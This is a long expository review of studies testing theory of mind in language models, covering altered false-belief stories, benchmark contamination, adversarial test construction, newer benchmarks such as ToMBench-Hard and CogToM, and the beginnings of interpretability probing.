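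Reversing the answer to a Social IQa item takes more work than reversing the answer to a false-belief story, where the right answer depends on what the character has seen or heard. In the Social IQa item about Kai's Amazon order, the right answer is "wait for the package". If Kai had lent a computer to a friend instead of ordering anything, "wait for the computer" should become the right answer. But Social IQa's gold answers are decided by vote, so each altered item would need a new vote.

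### Ullman's eight alterations

Ullman started from two stories that Kosinski had given to GPT-3.5. In the first, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside it and reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In the second, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While John is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. Asked to complete a sentence about where John thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave "basket" a probability of 98%.

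Ullman wrote four variations on each story, and the familiar answer is wrong in all of them. The table gives the probability that GPT-3.5 still assigned to that answer. The last column comes from a second prompt, about what Sam loves eating or where the character will look for the cat.

| Alteration | Old answer, belief prompt | Old answer, second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
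| Sam can't read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and Sam believes her | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are see-through | 94% | 90% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them, and John looks around the room | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

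GPT-3.5 preferred the old answer in 15 of the 16 cases, but not all 15 are equally convincing as errors. If Sam can't read the label or see into the bag, she has no reason to expect either chocolate or popcorn, so the model's mistake is its confidence in "chocolate". The versions with see-through containers, or with "in" changed to "on", partly test physical knowledge, because the model has to infer what someone can see.

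Four of the alterations need no such inference: the friend's tip, Sam's own label, Mark's phone call and the question about Mark. GPT-3.5 got these wrong too, so missing knowledge about transparent plastic can't be the whole explanation. Ullman also found that, across his variants, the label strongly affected the answer when Sam read it at the end of the story. That suggests the model relied on a simple cue, since what Sam knows about a bag she filled doesn't depend on when she last read the label.

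Ullman was looking for revealing exceptions, so his examples can't show how often models fail. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) quotes an objection, evidently Kosinski's, that Ullman had selected only two of 40 tasks.

### Requiring every version to be right

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) uses a stricter design than the one Ullman criticised. Each of the 40 tasks has a false-belief story, three closely matched controls in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. Reversing the popcorn story, for instance, would give a bag of chocolate labelled "popcorn", so a model couldn't succeed just by associating one of the two foods with bags. A model solves a task only if it answers all 16 prompts about the eight stories correctly, so one that always answered as if the character were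 mistaken would solve none.

Like FANToM's all-or-nothing score, this scoring gives no credit for a task if the model gets even one prompt wrong. If errors are independent, a model that answers each prompt correctly with probability *p* solves a 16-prompt task with probability *p*¹⁶.

*Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, similar to six-year-old children. If errors fell at random across prompts, these scores would correspond to about 90% and 98% accuracy on single prompts, and a modest gain in reliability would explain the whole difference. But GPT-3.5 might instead have failed one kind of control nearly every time, which would be a much more serious fault, and we can't tell which happened from the totals.

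In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend further controls to test explanations such as associative learning. They base this approach on research on animals and children, in which scientists gradually rule out such explanations using several kinds of evidence.

### How GPT-4 did on each alteration

Shapira and colleagues report a separate score for each alteration. They applied Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's original stories wherever the changes fit, and added stories in which the label was correct. One researcher wrote each new example and another checked it. The table shows results for the stories about moved objects. It includes text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, where the researchers report its results.

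| Version of the story | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original false belief | – | 97.5% |
| Someone tells the character about the move | – | 83.3% |
| The question is about the person who moved the object | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| "In" becomes "on" | 71.4% | 0% |
| The containers are see-through | 66.7% | 0% |

There were only 73 of these stories in all, so each alteration has few examples. Still, when GPT-4 scored 0% with two possible locations, it kept giving the answer to the original story rather than guessing, as the shortcut view predicts.

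In all the altered stories, the right answer is the object's real location. A model that always named that location would score 100% on them and 0% on the originals, without considering anyone's beliefs, so the older model's better scores on the altered stories don't mean that it understood more. Newer models did better on the original stories and worse on three of the four alterations, as one would expect if they had learned that characters in such stories are usually mistaken.

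In one story, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while they are still together in the room. ChatGPT predicted that Natalie would look in box A because she "did not witness" the move. Shapira and colleagues suggest that such stories are rare in training data because people seldom write down the obvious, and a character who knows what is going on makes a story boring.

Recitation is only a partial explanation, however, because GPT-4 usually gave the new answer when someone told the character about the move. A model that only repeated the familiar ending would have failed those stories too. GPT-4 did worst when the character could learn the truth only by seeing it.

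### What GPT-4 failed to infer about seeing

Pi and colleagues looked for the missing step by concentrating on the transparent version of the mislabelled container. In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam" in the freezer. She reads the label and is delighted with her find. The model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

The researchers added one piece of information at a time to 14 such stories and sampled 20 answers from each model for every version. If a model's accuracy rose after an addition, the model probably hadn't already inferred that information. They tested the last two versions only on GPT-4, since OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3.5 model by then.

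| Version | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| Anna looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| Anna looks and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| Anna looks and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
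| Anna looks and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Telling the models that anyone can see inside the transparent container made no difference, so either this wasn't the missing step or supplying it wasn't enough. Saying that Anna looks at the container helped somewhat. GPT-4 became reliable only when the story said that she recognises what is inside, which people would take for granted.

The last two rows test other explanations. The sentence about recognising the label is equally long and puts the same distance between the first mention of the label and the answer, but it raised GPT-4's accuracy by only seven points. The sentence about visualising mentions Anna's mind without saying that she recognises anything, and raised accuracy by 35 points. That is about half of the 69-point gain from recognition, so drawing attention to what is in Anna's mind or in the container seems to account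 for a good part of the effect.

The order of events could also matter. In the original version, Anna's delight comes straight after she reads the label, so it sounds as if the word "jam" pleased her. If her delight follows the added sentence, it comes straight after she recognises the contents. The added sentence may therefore change what she seems to be delighted about, as well as what she knows. Mentioning her delight before she reads or looks at anything would help to separate these two effects.

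Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns, because the repaired stories are no more similar to Kosinski's originals than the stories it failed. This seems right, since a model that always repeated the label would have stayed near its original score whatever the story said Anna recognised. But they treat the missing inference as part of theory of mind, so they don't excuse the failure as only a gap in physical knowledge. Their result covers only one of Ullman's eight alterations, and it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 answered as if no friend had told Sam about the popcorn.

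### People get some of these stories wrong

Ullman said his alterations shouldn't matter to anyone with theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested this on 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations. GPT models also did badly on the altered stories, as in earlier studies. People do almost perfectly on the standard stories, so the alterations evidently make the task harder for people too.

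Failing an altered story is therefore weaker evidence of a missing ability than it seems, but people's failures still differ from models' failures. A person who skims an online questionnaire may recognize a familiar puzzle and miss the word "transparent". The same person would probably notice the mistake on a second reading, whereas GPT-4 gave the same wrong answers when Shapira and colleagues reran their tests.

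Strachan and colleagues are cautious about both sets of failures. Someone who gets the transparent version wrong may be following the familiar script or may not have considered what transparency implies. Researchers could tell these apart by giving people the versions that Pi and colleagues wrote. If people also improved only when the story said that Anna recognises the contents, the wording would be a more likely cause than anything peculiar to models.

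### Seven new stories for reasoning models

Ullman's stories have been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned the answers. De Haan and colleagues therefore wrote new stories on the same principles and gave them to four reasoning models, and to Claude with its thinking switched off. They report scores for 14 questions, but these cover only seven stories, with two questions about each. A model got full marks for a right answer with sound reasoning, and half marks if its reasoning came close or if it corrected itself when the researchers asked why.

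| Model | Five other stories | See-through containers | "On" instead of "in" | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% | 71% |
| GPT-5, high effort | 85% | 50% | 0% | 68% |
| Grok 3 mini | 90% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 0% | 0% | 64% |
| Claude, no thinking | 70% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

These results are much better than GPT-3.5's and fit the view that reasoning makes models more reliable, but seven stories can't establish much. Claude did better with thinking on four stories and equally well with or without it on the other three. If thinking made no difference, and each of those four stories was equally likely to favour either setting, all four would favour thinking one time in 16. Claude's perfect record covers only five stories, and a model that failed 45% of such stories would still get all five right about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

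Claude without thinking also got some of its marks by changing its answer when asked to explain it. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes a label and then reads "nike shoes" on it. Claude first answered that Jake would believe the label. Asked why, it replied "You're right to question this!" and gave the correct answer. De Haan and colleagues take this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but didn't do so reliably. It may also have treated "why?" as a hint that it was wrong and switched to the only other obvious answer.

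Nearly every model failed on two of the stories. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school. Lin moves the flower to an aquarium and leaves, then Adu comes back. In the other, Lin moves the flower from the top of a chest to the top of a suitcase. De Haan and colleagues count the aquarium and the suitcase as correct, because Adu should be able to see the flower when he enters.

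Those answers are reasonable but open to dispute. Neither story mentions Adu looking around, although in Ullman's version of the second story, John does. Both end with the statement that Adu "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which invites the reader to expect a mistake. The wording of one question, about where Adu "will look for" the flower, suggests that he hasn't spotted it yet. A reader who imagines Adu just inside the door could sensibly say that he will go to the chest. De Haan and colleagues report no human answers to these stories, so it is unclear how many people would agree with theirs.

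One proposed explanation is that the models failed because the stories require a mental picture of the room. A simpler possibility is that the models didn't assume that Adu looked around. An easy test would be to add a sentence saying that Adu did, as Ullman did for John. If a model then answered correctly, it would have shown that it could work out what Adu could see. GPT-3.5 still failed when John looked around, but that is weak evidence of how Claude or GPT-5 would do.

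One of the questions GPT-5 got wrong is also unclear. Jake is driving to Leiden and comes to a sign with directions, but he can't read. The question is which way he will turn, and nothing in the story determines the answer.

### The "classic false belief task"

Claude's reasoning about the flower on the suitcase at first looks clearly like recitation. It labels the story "a classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. It does not address whether the flower is in plain view, the only detail that sets this story apart from the classic version.

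But the phrase is weak evidence. Before answering, Claude listed the events in order, correctly placed the flower on the chest and then on the suitcase, and reasoned from the last thing Adu knew. That is the right method if Adu hasn't looked around yet. A psychologist might well use the same phrase before solving the problem properly. De Haan and colleagues also found models describing ordinary false-belief stories as classic examples while answering them correctly.

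Researchers would learn more by comparing how often such phrases occur before right and wrong answers to altered stories. They could also disguise the story's familiar structure, for example by telling the events out of order or replacing the absent character with someone reading an outdated message. If the errors then disappeared, recitation would be the best explanation.

### More effort, different errors

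De Haan and colleagues also present another group's results on a paraphrased version of ToMi, designed to remove misleading regularities from the original wording. The results give separate scores for stories in which a character's belief is false and stories in which it is true. The scores are in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 questions of each kind, far more than seven stories can provide.

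The last column below combines the two scores:

D = A_false + A_true − 100.

When a model chooses between two locations, D is how much more often, in percentage points, it predicts a mistaken belief when the character has one than when the character doesn't. A perfect model scores 100. A model that guesses or always predicts a mistaken belief scores 0.

| Model | False belief | True belief | D |
|---|---|---|---|
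| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0% | 59.5% | 36.5 |
| o1, low effort | 98.5% | 37.0% | 35.5 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0% | 49.0% | 46 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% | 28 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 90.5% | 38.5% | 29 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% | 28 |

All the reasoning models in the table separate the two kinds of story better than GPT-4o, which gives some support to the ability view. But o1 and o3-mini often get the easier-looking stories wrong, as ChatGPT did with Natalie's ring. Faulty gold answers can't explain a score as low as 28.5%, since Mousavi and colleagues found them in only about one in 12 of the original ToMi questions they checked. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better.

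The most telling result is that raising o3-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy on false-belief stories by 37 points and lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories by the same amount. The model became more likely to attribute a mistaken belief to a character, but no better at telling when the character had one. On a benchmark of only false-belief stories, its accuracy would have risen from 62.5% to nearly 100%, which would have looked like near-perfect understanding.

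## How do models do on new tests and tests written to defeat them?

When Sap and colleagues released Social IQa in 2019, they published its training and development items with the gold answers. Text collected from the web since then may include those items, or papers and tutorials that quote them. A model tested on the item about Tracy in the elevator could therefore have already been trained on it, along with its answer. The longer a benchmark stays public, the more copies exist and the harder it is to keep them out of training data.

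Contamination can happen without anyone copying a benchmark's files. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool that searches web crawls for exact strings of text. The paper traces one question from MMLU, a benchmark of academic questions, to a practice website that included the right answer but listed the options in a slightly different order. It also traces a benchmark's mathematics problem to a site that publishes the original exams.

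### Looking for test items in training data

A developer can search its own training data for overlaps with test items. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's researchers looked for sequences of tokens that appear in both. They repeated the search with minimum lengths from 10 to 50 tokens, because short matches may come from unrelated documents, in which case the model never saw the item as a whole.

They then checked whether contamination had affected the scores. They sorted the items into four overlapping groups by how contaminated they were, and calculated for each group

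Z = (X̄ − μₙ) / σₙ,

where X̄ is the model's average score on the *n* items in the group, and μₙ and σₙ are the mean and standard deviation to expect from random samples of *n* items. They concluded that contamination had affected a benchmark only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups.

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that models generally did worse on test items that had leaked without their answers than on items that had leaked with them. Models sometimes did worse on the items leaked without answers than on clean items.

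Outsiders usually can't search a commercial model's training data, but they can check whether it has memorized test items, for instance by giving it the first half of an item and seeing whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If it does, that is strong evidence of contamination. Not reproducing the text is only weak evidence against contamination, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it.

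Newer models may have seen more test questions in training. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on tax-law questions at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini also answered more of the questions correctly, 95% against 86%, but it is newer and stronger, so it might have done better anyway. The models also translated each case into a logic program that worked out the answer, and accuracy on that task had little to do with contamination. This slightly favours memory as the explanation for Gemini's higher score, since a generally stronger model should have done better on both tasks.

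Researchers can also compare a model's score on published items with its score on new ones. *ConStat* (2024) compares benchmark scores with scores on reworded versions of the same items, new items of the same kind, and a different benchmark for the same ability. On ARC, the school science benchmark, the small model InternLM-2-7B had an estimated advantage on published questions of 3.4 points over new questions but only 0.9 over reworded ones. Rewording a leaked item is therefore a weak test, because the model may still recognise it.

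### Contamination on Social IQa

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), 63% of Social IQa's items overlapped with Llama 3's training data. The overlap raised scores by an estimated 2.0 to 2.6 points, depending on the model's size. If this estimate is the score on all items minus the score on items without overlap, the models scored up to about 4 points higher (2.6 / 0.63) on the overlapping items than on the rest.

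These figures could be too high. Meta's researchers set the threshold for contamination where the estimated benefit was greatest. They also searched for matches of only eight tokens, about the length of the question "What will Kai want to do next?" Seeing such a common question in training would not help a model find the answer. Items made of common phrases might also be easier to answer, whether or not a model has seen them.

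For older models, *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) reports no significant benefit on Social IQa from overlap with Llama 1's training data or the Pile, a large public collection of text. Shapira and colleagues also found no significant difference between GPT-4's scores on public and secret Social IQa questions. Contamination therefore probably added a few points to these models' scores, enough to change their ranking but much too little to explain a score of 80%.

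None of these checks covers a model from 2026. Chung and colleagues, who tested seven 2026 models on nine public theory-of-mind benchmarks, say they can't rule out contamination. For false-belief stories, searching for exact matches would miss most contamination, because the training data contains so many retellings of the Sally and Ann story. New tests avoid some of this uncertainty, at least until they end up in training data too.

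### Replacing the wrong answers that a model can spot

Some researchers build tests around a model's weaknesses. An early example is HellaSwag, the successor to SWAG. SWAG, released in 2018, asks which of four endings follows a video caption. A language model wrote the three wrong endings. People scored 88% and the best models scored under 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how. BERT still scored 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone. When they restored the captions but shuffled the words in each ending, it lost less than ten points. It scored 60.4% even with shuffled endings and no captions, compared with 25% for guessing. BERT had mostly learned to tell human writing from the output of a weak language model.

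They built HellaSwag with a stronger version of adversarial filtering, the method that Social IQa's designers had used lightly:

1. A language model writes many more wrong endings than the test needs.
2. The researchers split the items at random and train a classifier on one part to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that the classifier spots easily.
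4. They make a new random split, train a new classifier and repeat until its accuracy stops falling.
5. People read the surviving wrong endings and reject any that sound realistic.

People scored 95.6% on HellaSwag. BERT-Large, which had been used to filter the test's wrong answers, scored 47.3%. OpenAI's first GPT scored 41.7%, and an older system that had scored 59% on SWAG scored 33.3%. When BERT-Large was trained on SWAG instead, it scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, even though the two tests ask almost the same kind of question.

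Selection also raised the human score. On the items from video captions, people at first scored only 60%. The researchers then replaced wrong endings that people found realistic and kept the 25,000 captions on which workers agreed most, and the human score rose to 94%. BERT's score also rose, but by much less. This was a sensible way to remove unfair items, but the gap between people and BERT is partly a result of selecting items that were easy for people and hard for BERT.

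### What a selected failure can show

One objection to such tests is that a model will always look bad on questions chosen because it got them wrong. Someone could give a good student 0% by grading only the questions the student missed in ten years of school.

Such a test is also unfair as a ranking. Suppose, with invented figures, that models A and B each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly, and that 8% of the pool defeats both. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores

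1 − 0.08 / 0.20 = 60%.

B looks far better than A, although they are equally good on the whole pool. If the two models' errors were unrelated, B would still score its usual 80% on A's mistakes. The drop to 60% shows that they share some weaknesses, which could come from similar training data or from questions that are hard for everyone. Human scores help to separate these explanations, because people should also do badly on questions that are vague or have wrong gold answers.

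A fair adversarial test therefore needs scores from people and from models that played no part in choosing the questions. HellaSwag has both, but the other models' low scores are weak evidence of a shared gap in common sense, because most of those models were weaker than BERT. ALBERT also later scored high when given only the endings, which means the filter had missed many giveaways.

### Searching for stories that a model gets wrong

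ExploreToM applies the adversarial approach to theory of mind. *OSCToM* (Srishty, Sakkhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how its stories start as lists of actions in a small formal language, so a program can track what each character knows. ExploreToM's designers used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find difficult combinations of actions. A\* keeps a collection of unfinished stories and repeatedly extends the one judged most likely to produce questions that the target model gets wrong, based on the results so far and an estimate of what is still to come.

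An advantage over filtering is that the program can work out the correct answers from the actions, so the search doesn't fill the test with questions that the model answered correctly but the answer key marks wrong. But searching for failures doesn't remove shortcuts. In the audit by Zhong and colleagues, simple rules about rooms and containers correctly answered 87% of ExploreToM's questions. The questions also aren't always hard for other models. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, scored about 60% without training on them.

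Srishty and colleagues object that A\* can't learn from experience and may favour stories with a lot of information over stories with a difficult structure. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a story generator to look for what they call observer-self conflict, in which one character believes something and thinks another believes the opposite. Ann has this conflict at the end of the classic story, since she knows the ball is in the box and expects Sally to think it is in the basket. OSCToM adds lies, double bluffs, one-way mirrors and planted false memories, with up to four nested beliefs.

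Asking a large model to judge the difficulty of each story would have been too slow, at about 14 seconds per story. Instead, Llama 3.3 70B labelled 10,000 stories, and six small classifiers learned from its labels. One classifier rejects stories without a false belief. The other five each give a score between 0 and 1, and the generator tries to maximise

R = 0.40 S_conflict + 0.30 S_depth + 0.15 S_deception + 0.075 S_social + 0.075 S_time.

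The scores measure, in order, observer-self conflict, how deeply beliefs are nested, how much deception there is, how much the characters communicate, and how many relevant changes happen over time. Llama then turns the chosen actions into prose.

This largely avoids the objection about selected failures, because the reward depends on features of the story, not on whether a tested model answers wrongly. But it leaves open whether the stories are hard. Srishty and colleagues tried four learning algorithms, which produced stories of almost the same average difficulty (0.515 to 0.519), though two earned far less reward. The algorithm they chose produced the stories with the lowest average difficulty. They used the 15,000 resulting examples for training and have not yet released a separate test, so there are no scores from people or outside models on these stories.

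Training on the stories raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on FANToM, the benchmark of conversations that people join and leave, from 66% to 76%. Its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.3%. The paper's headline comparison shows a much larger difference on FANToM, with 76% against 0.2% for a model trained on ExploreToM. But the 0.2% comes from earlier work and is far below what guessing would achieve on two-way questions, so it is probably a stricter kind of score, such as the share of conversations with every answer right.

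### ToMBench-Hard

Wu and colleagues created ToMBench-Hard, a difficult test with 800 multiple-choice questions about six abilities, to accompany their Social-R1 training method. One author and a graduate student in psychology wrote the stories, questions, options and answers by hand. They used some of the same devices as Ullman, such as giving characters different information or letting something change out of a character's sight.

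Ten trained graduate students, half in computer science and half in social psychology, checked the questions. Two of them answered each question independently, and the group discussed disagreements and revised the questions. The researchers don't describe discarding questions that a model got right, so that kind of selection shouldn't explain the low scores.

Wu and colleagues give the experts' score as 87% in their text and 89% in their tables. On ToM-RL, an easier public set, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 scored 87% and o3 scored 88%. All three models did much worse on ToMBench-Hard.

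| Ability | Questions | People | DeepSeek-R1 | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 243 | 90% | 57% | 38% | 26% |
| Belief | 186 | 84% | 46% | 54% | 55% |
| Emotion | 143 | 91% | 73% | 83% | 77% |
| Knowledge | 96 | 85% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Desire | 82 | 89% | 58% | 58% | 54% |
| Non-literal language | 50 | 94% | 79% | 71% | 71% |
| Average of the six | 800 | 89% | 61% | 59% | 56% |

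Wu and colleagues call this drop of 26 to 31 points the "shortcut illusion" and attribute the high scores on the easier set to matching familiar templates. Human scores on ToMBench-Hard make it unlikely that its questions are simply too hard. But the easier set has no human score. If people would answer nearly all of its questions correctly, their scores also drop by more than ten points on ToMBench-Hard, and less of the models' drop is specific to them.

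Some of the gold answers are also doubtful. In one item, Isabella loves rainforests and wildlife, while her mother prefers museums and historic districts. Isabella invites Ethan on a trip, and the question is where. The gold answer is a tour of museums and heritage sites, but Ethan's tastes aren't in the story. A matching item, in which a lawyer invites a painter to an event, makes sense because the painter's tastes are given and a considerate host would choose a gallery. For Isabella's trip, DeepSeek-R1 chose the rainforest, which is at least as good an answer as the museum tour, but Wu and colleagues present this choice as an example of the model's poor reasoning.

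Faults like this would have to be very common to explain the whole gap, since people agreed with the answer key on nearly nine questions in ten. But that comparison is fair only if those people didn't help set the key.

The scores on the intention questions also look odd, because GPT-5's 26% is about what guessing among four options would give and is below the 34% that the far smaller Qwen3-32B scored. In one item, Jack is studying in a library while Emily listens to music. He praises the song and his own headphones and asks if she would like to use them. The gold answer is that he wants her to turn the volume down. A model that takes Jack's offer literally would get this wrong, so the low scores could come from missing hints, or from answers that reflect a different view from two writers' of how often people hint.

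Wu and colleagues' training experiment suggests that the pattern is quite easy to learn. They trained Qwen3-8B on 700 of the questions and tested it on the other 100. Its score on the 39 intention questions in the test set rose from 17 correct to 31, while GPT-5 got 14. The model probably learned something narrow about these questions, since 700 examples are unlikely to give a small model a better understanding of intentions than GPT-5 has. After the same training, its accuracy barely changed on Social IQa (77.3% to 77.5%) but rose on Hi-ToM (55% to 71%) and SimpleToM (62% to 97%), so some of what it learned was useful elsewhere.

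### Forty-six tasks from psychology

Researchers can also test models on questions that are unfamiliar but not written to defeat them. For *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) searched the psychology literature for ways of testing theory of mind, adapted them as multiple-choice questions and invented four tasks of their own. The benchmark has 46 tasks and 8,513 items in Chinese and English. They had 22 models answer without writing out their reasoning first. Each model saw every question five times, with the options in different orders.

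Early models such as Llama 2 scored between 45% and 55%, and the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, scored above 80%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. GPT-5.1 may have had an advantage, because it wrote most of the questions from human examples. Pairs of graduate students then answered the questions, and the researchers revised or dropped those on which the students and GPT-5.1 disagreed. But Qwen3-235B scored about as high, so the advantage can't have been large.

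The averages combine very uneven results. Most models scored between 80% and 95% on questions about emotions, desires and non-literal language. On questions about what another person perceives, the median score was only about 20%, although the human annotators agreed with each other every time. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on a task about hidden emotions, which children learn to solve fairly late, but 62% on a much easier task about whether someone knows about something they have or haven't seen. GPT-4 had the same kind of trouble with transparent containers. Different researchers, using different stories several years apart, have therefore found that models have trouble inferring what someone knows from what they can see.

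There are two reasons to be cautious about the perception result. First, GPT-5.1 couldn't write usable new questions for one spatial task, so the researchers used a program to swap different objects into five examples. A model that misunderstands one layout will therefore get dozens of near-copies wrong. Second, written reasoning should help a model work out what someone can see from the other side of a room, but the models weren't allowed to use it.

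Tong and colleagues compared tasks from earlier language-model benchmarks with ones they had added. Average accuracy was mostly 90–100% on the old tasks, but between 0% and 60% on many of the new ones. The shortcut view predicts such a drop, but the old tasks may just be easier. Some of the added tasks have also been used in psychology for decades. One of the harder ones comes from a 1997 study of whether toddlers understand that other people can like food they themselves dislike. The models' training data surely included descriptions of that study, but this didn't raise their scores much.

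Models do better on some tasks for older children than on tasks for toddlers. The results are evidence that a high score on emotions doesn't guarantee a decent score on perception. Tong and colleagues suggest that models simulate theory of mind by matching patterns in language, but this doesn't follow from the order of difficulty, because a system that learns from text could reasonably acquire abilities in a different order from a child who learns by looking and moving around.

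### An unfamiliar game

Rocca and colleagues' word game, described above with a chef and a gardener, differs most from the usual stories. A Schelling point is a choice that people settle on without communicating because it stands out to all of them. In this game, the word that stands out depends on which player knows the other's profession. Models had no published examples of the game to learn from before its release in July 2026.

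Each of the 14 models played 90 games against a copy of itself, covering every combination of ten sets of words, three states of knowledge and three prompts. When only one player knew the other's profession, both players picked the expected word in 20–30% of games for most models. That is well above chance, since two players choosing at random from four words would both pick it in 1 game out of 16, or about 6%. When neither knew, most models made the expected choice in only 10–30% of games even when prompted to consider the other player's knowledge, and almost never without that prompt. Players who chose wrongly usually picked a word that suited their own profession.

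Even when both players knew both professions, most models missed the expected word in more than half of their games. In that version, a player only needs to find the word that suits both jobs, so some failures must have come from trouble with the game or the words, not with tracking what each player knew. In many cases, the models also correctly described in their written reasoning what each player knew and still failed to match.

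The game has no human scores yet, so nobody knows how often two people would choose "house". In some sets, the expected answer is hard to determine. For example, a chef and a software engineer are supposed to choose "server", and a marine biologist and a mathematics teacher are supposed to choose "school". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the sets of words and played best, perhaps partly because it had grouped the words by its own associations. With ten games for each combination of prompt and knowledge, a score of 30% has a standard error of about 14 points.

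### Do different tests agree?

If tests by different researchers measure the same ability, they should rank models in a similar order. Chung and colleagues provide the data to check this in *Jev-ToM* (October 2026), where they gave 12 models 11,117 questions from nine existing benchmarks. Five of the models, including Jev, choose from a list of options instead of writing text. The table shows six of the 12 models.

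| Model | CogToM | ToMATO | SimpleToM | Hi-ToM | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.3% | 83.6% | 59.1% | 59.7% | 73.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1% | 81.6% | 55.2% | 55.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 81.5% | 81.9% | 49.7% | 64.9% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.7% | 66.8% | 67.0% | 41.6% | 65.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% | 62.6% | 65.3% | 18.2% | 57.6% |
| Valen | 39.4% | 32.7% | 75.1% | 33.1% | 49.5% |

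CogToM and ToMATO rank the 12 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of about 0.91 calculated from these scores. One adapts tasks from psychology, and the other uses conversations between role-playing models. The measurement view predicts that tests this different will disagree about the same models, so their agreement is evidence against it. But the group includes some very weak models, which would probably come last on any test of reading. SimpleToM's ranking is almost uncorrelated with the other two (about 0.05 and 0.03), and Valen, one of the worst models overall, scores highest on it. Either SimpleToM measures a separate ability, or habits such as always assuming ignorance affect its scores so much that better models gain no advantage.

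Even the average depends on which questions are included. Jev leads GPT-3.5 by 1.6 points overall, but GPT-3.5 leads by 1.8 without the benchmarks' control questions, which check things such as memory for the facts.

These scores aren't a good guide to progress. A 2023 version of GPT-3.5 is unlikely to have better theory of mind than GPT-5.6-Luna, and the same version did far worse on SimpleToM's awareness questions when Gu and colleagues tested it. Most of the chat models could write only 32 tokens, which left almost no room for reasoning, and Luna ran at low effort. None of the studies of ToMBench-Hard, CogToM, the word game or the nine benchmarks includes the strongest models of late 2026.

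Comparing Jev's probabilities with its errors shows whether it is less confident on questions it is more likely to get wrong. On both ToMATO and SimpleToM, it gave its chosen answer a probability of at least 90% on about 47% of the questions. Of those answers, 1.8% were wrong on ToMATO and 34.9% were wrong on SimpleToM.

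## What the inside of the model shows about how it answers

Because a test has a limited number of questions, more than one method can answer them all correctly. A model with a high score on Hi-ToM, for example, may be tracking what each character believes, or it may have learned the rule about where the object was when the outermost character left. Harder questions can eliminate one rule, but others will still fit the correct answers. Some researchers therefore look inside the model for the process that produces its answers.

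A language model turns each token of a story into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates them through dozens of layers. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. The activations at the last token determine the next word, which in most of these experiments is the answer.

### Reading the activity and changing it

Probing tests whether the activations contain a particular fact, such as whether a character believes something. Researchers collect activations from many stories, label each story with the fact, and train a simple classifier to predict the label:

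p = σ(w · x + b),

where x is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability. If the classifier does well on new stories, the fact is there in an easily readable form. But the model may not use it. A probe could probably also detect that a story takes place in a café, which has no bearing on what anyone believes.

In an intervention, researchers change the activations and check whether the answer changes as they predicted. They can copy in activations from another story (patching), shift the activations in a chosen direction (steering) or set some to zero (ablation). This is stronger evidence because it tests whether the model uses the information. It still needs a control, since a large enough disturbance will change almost any answer.

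### What Noor believes about the milk

Zhu, Zhang and Wang used both methods in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024). In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The researchers added a statement about what the pitcher contains and trained probes on Mistral-7B, a small open model, to detect whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

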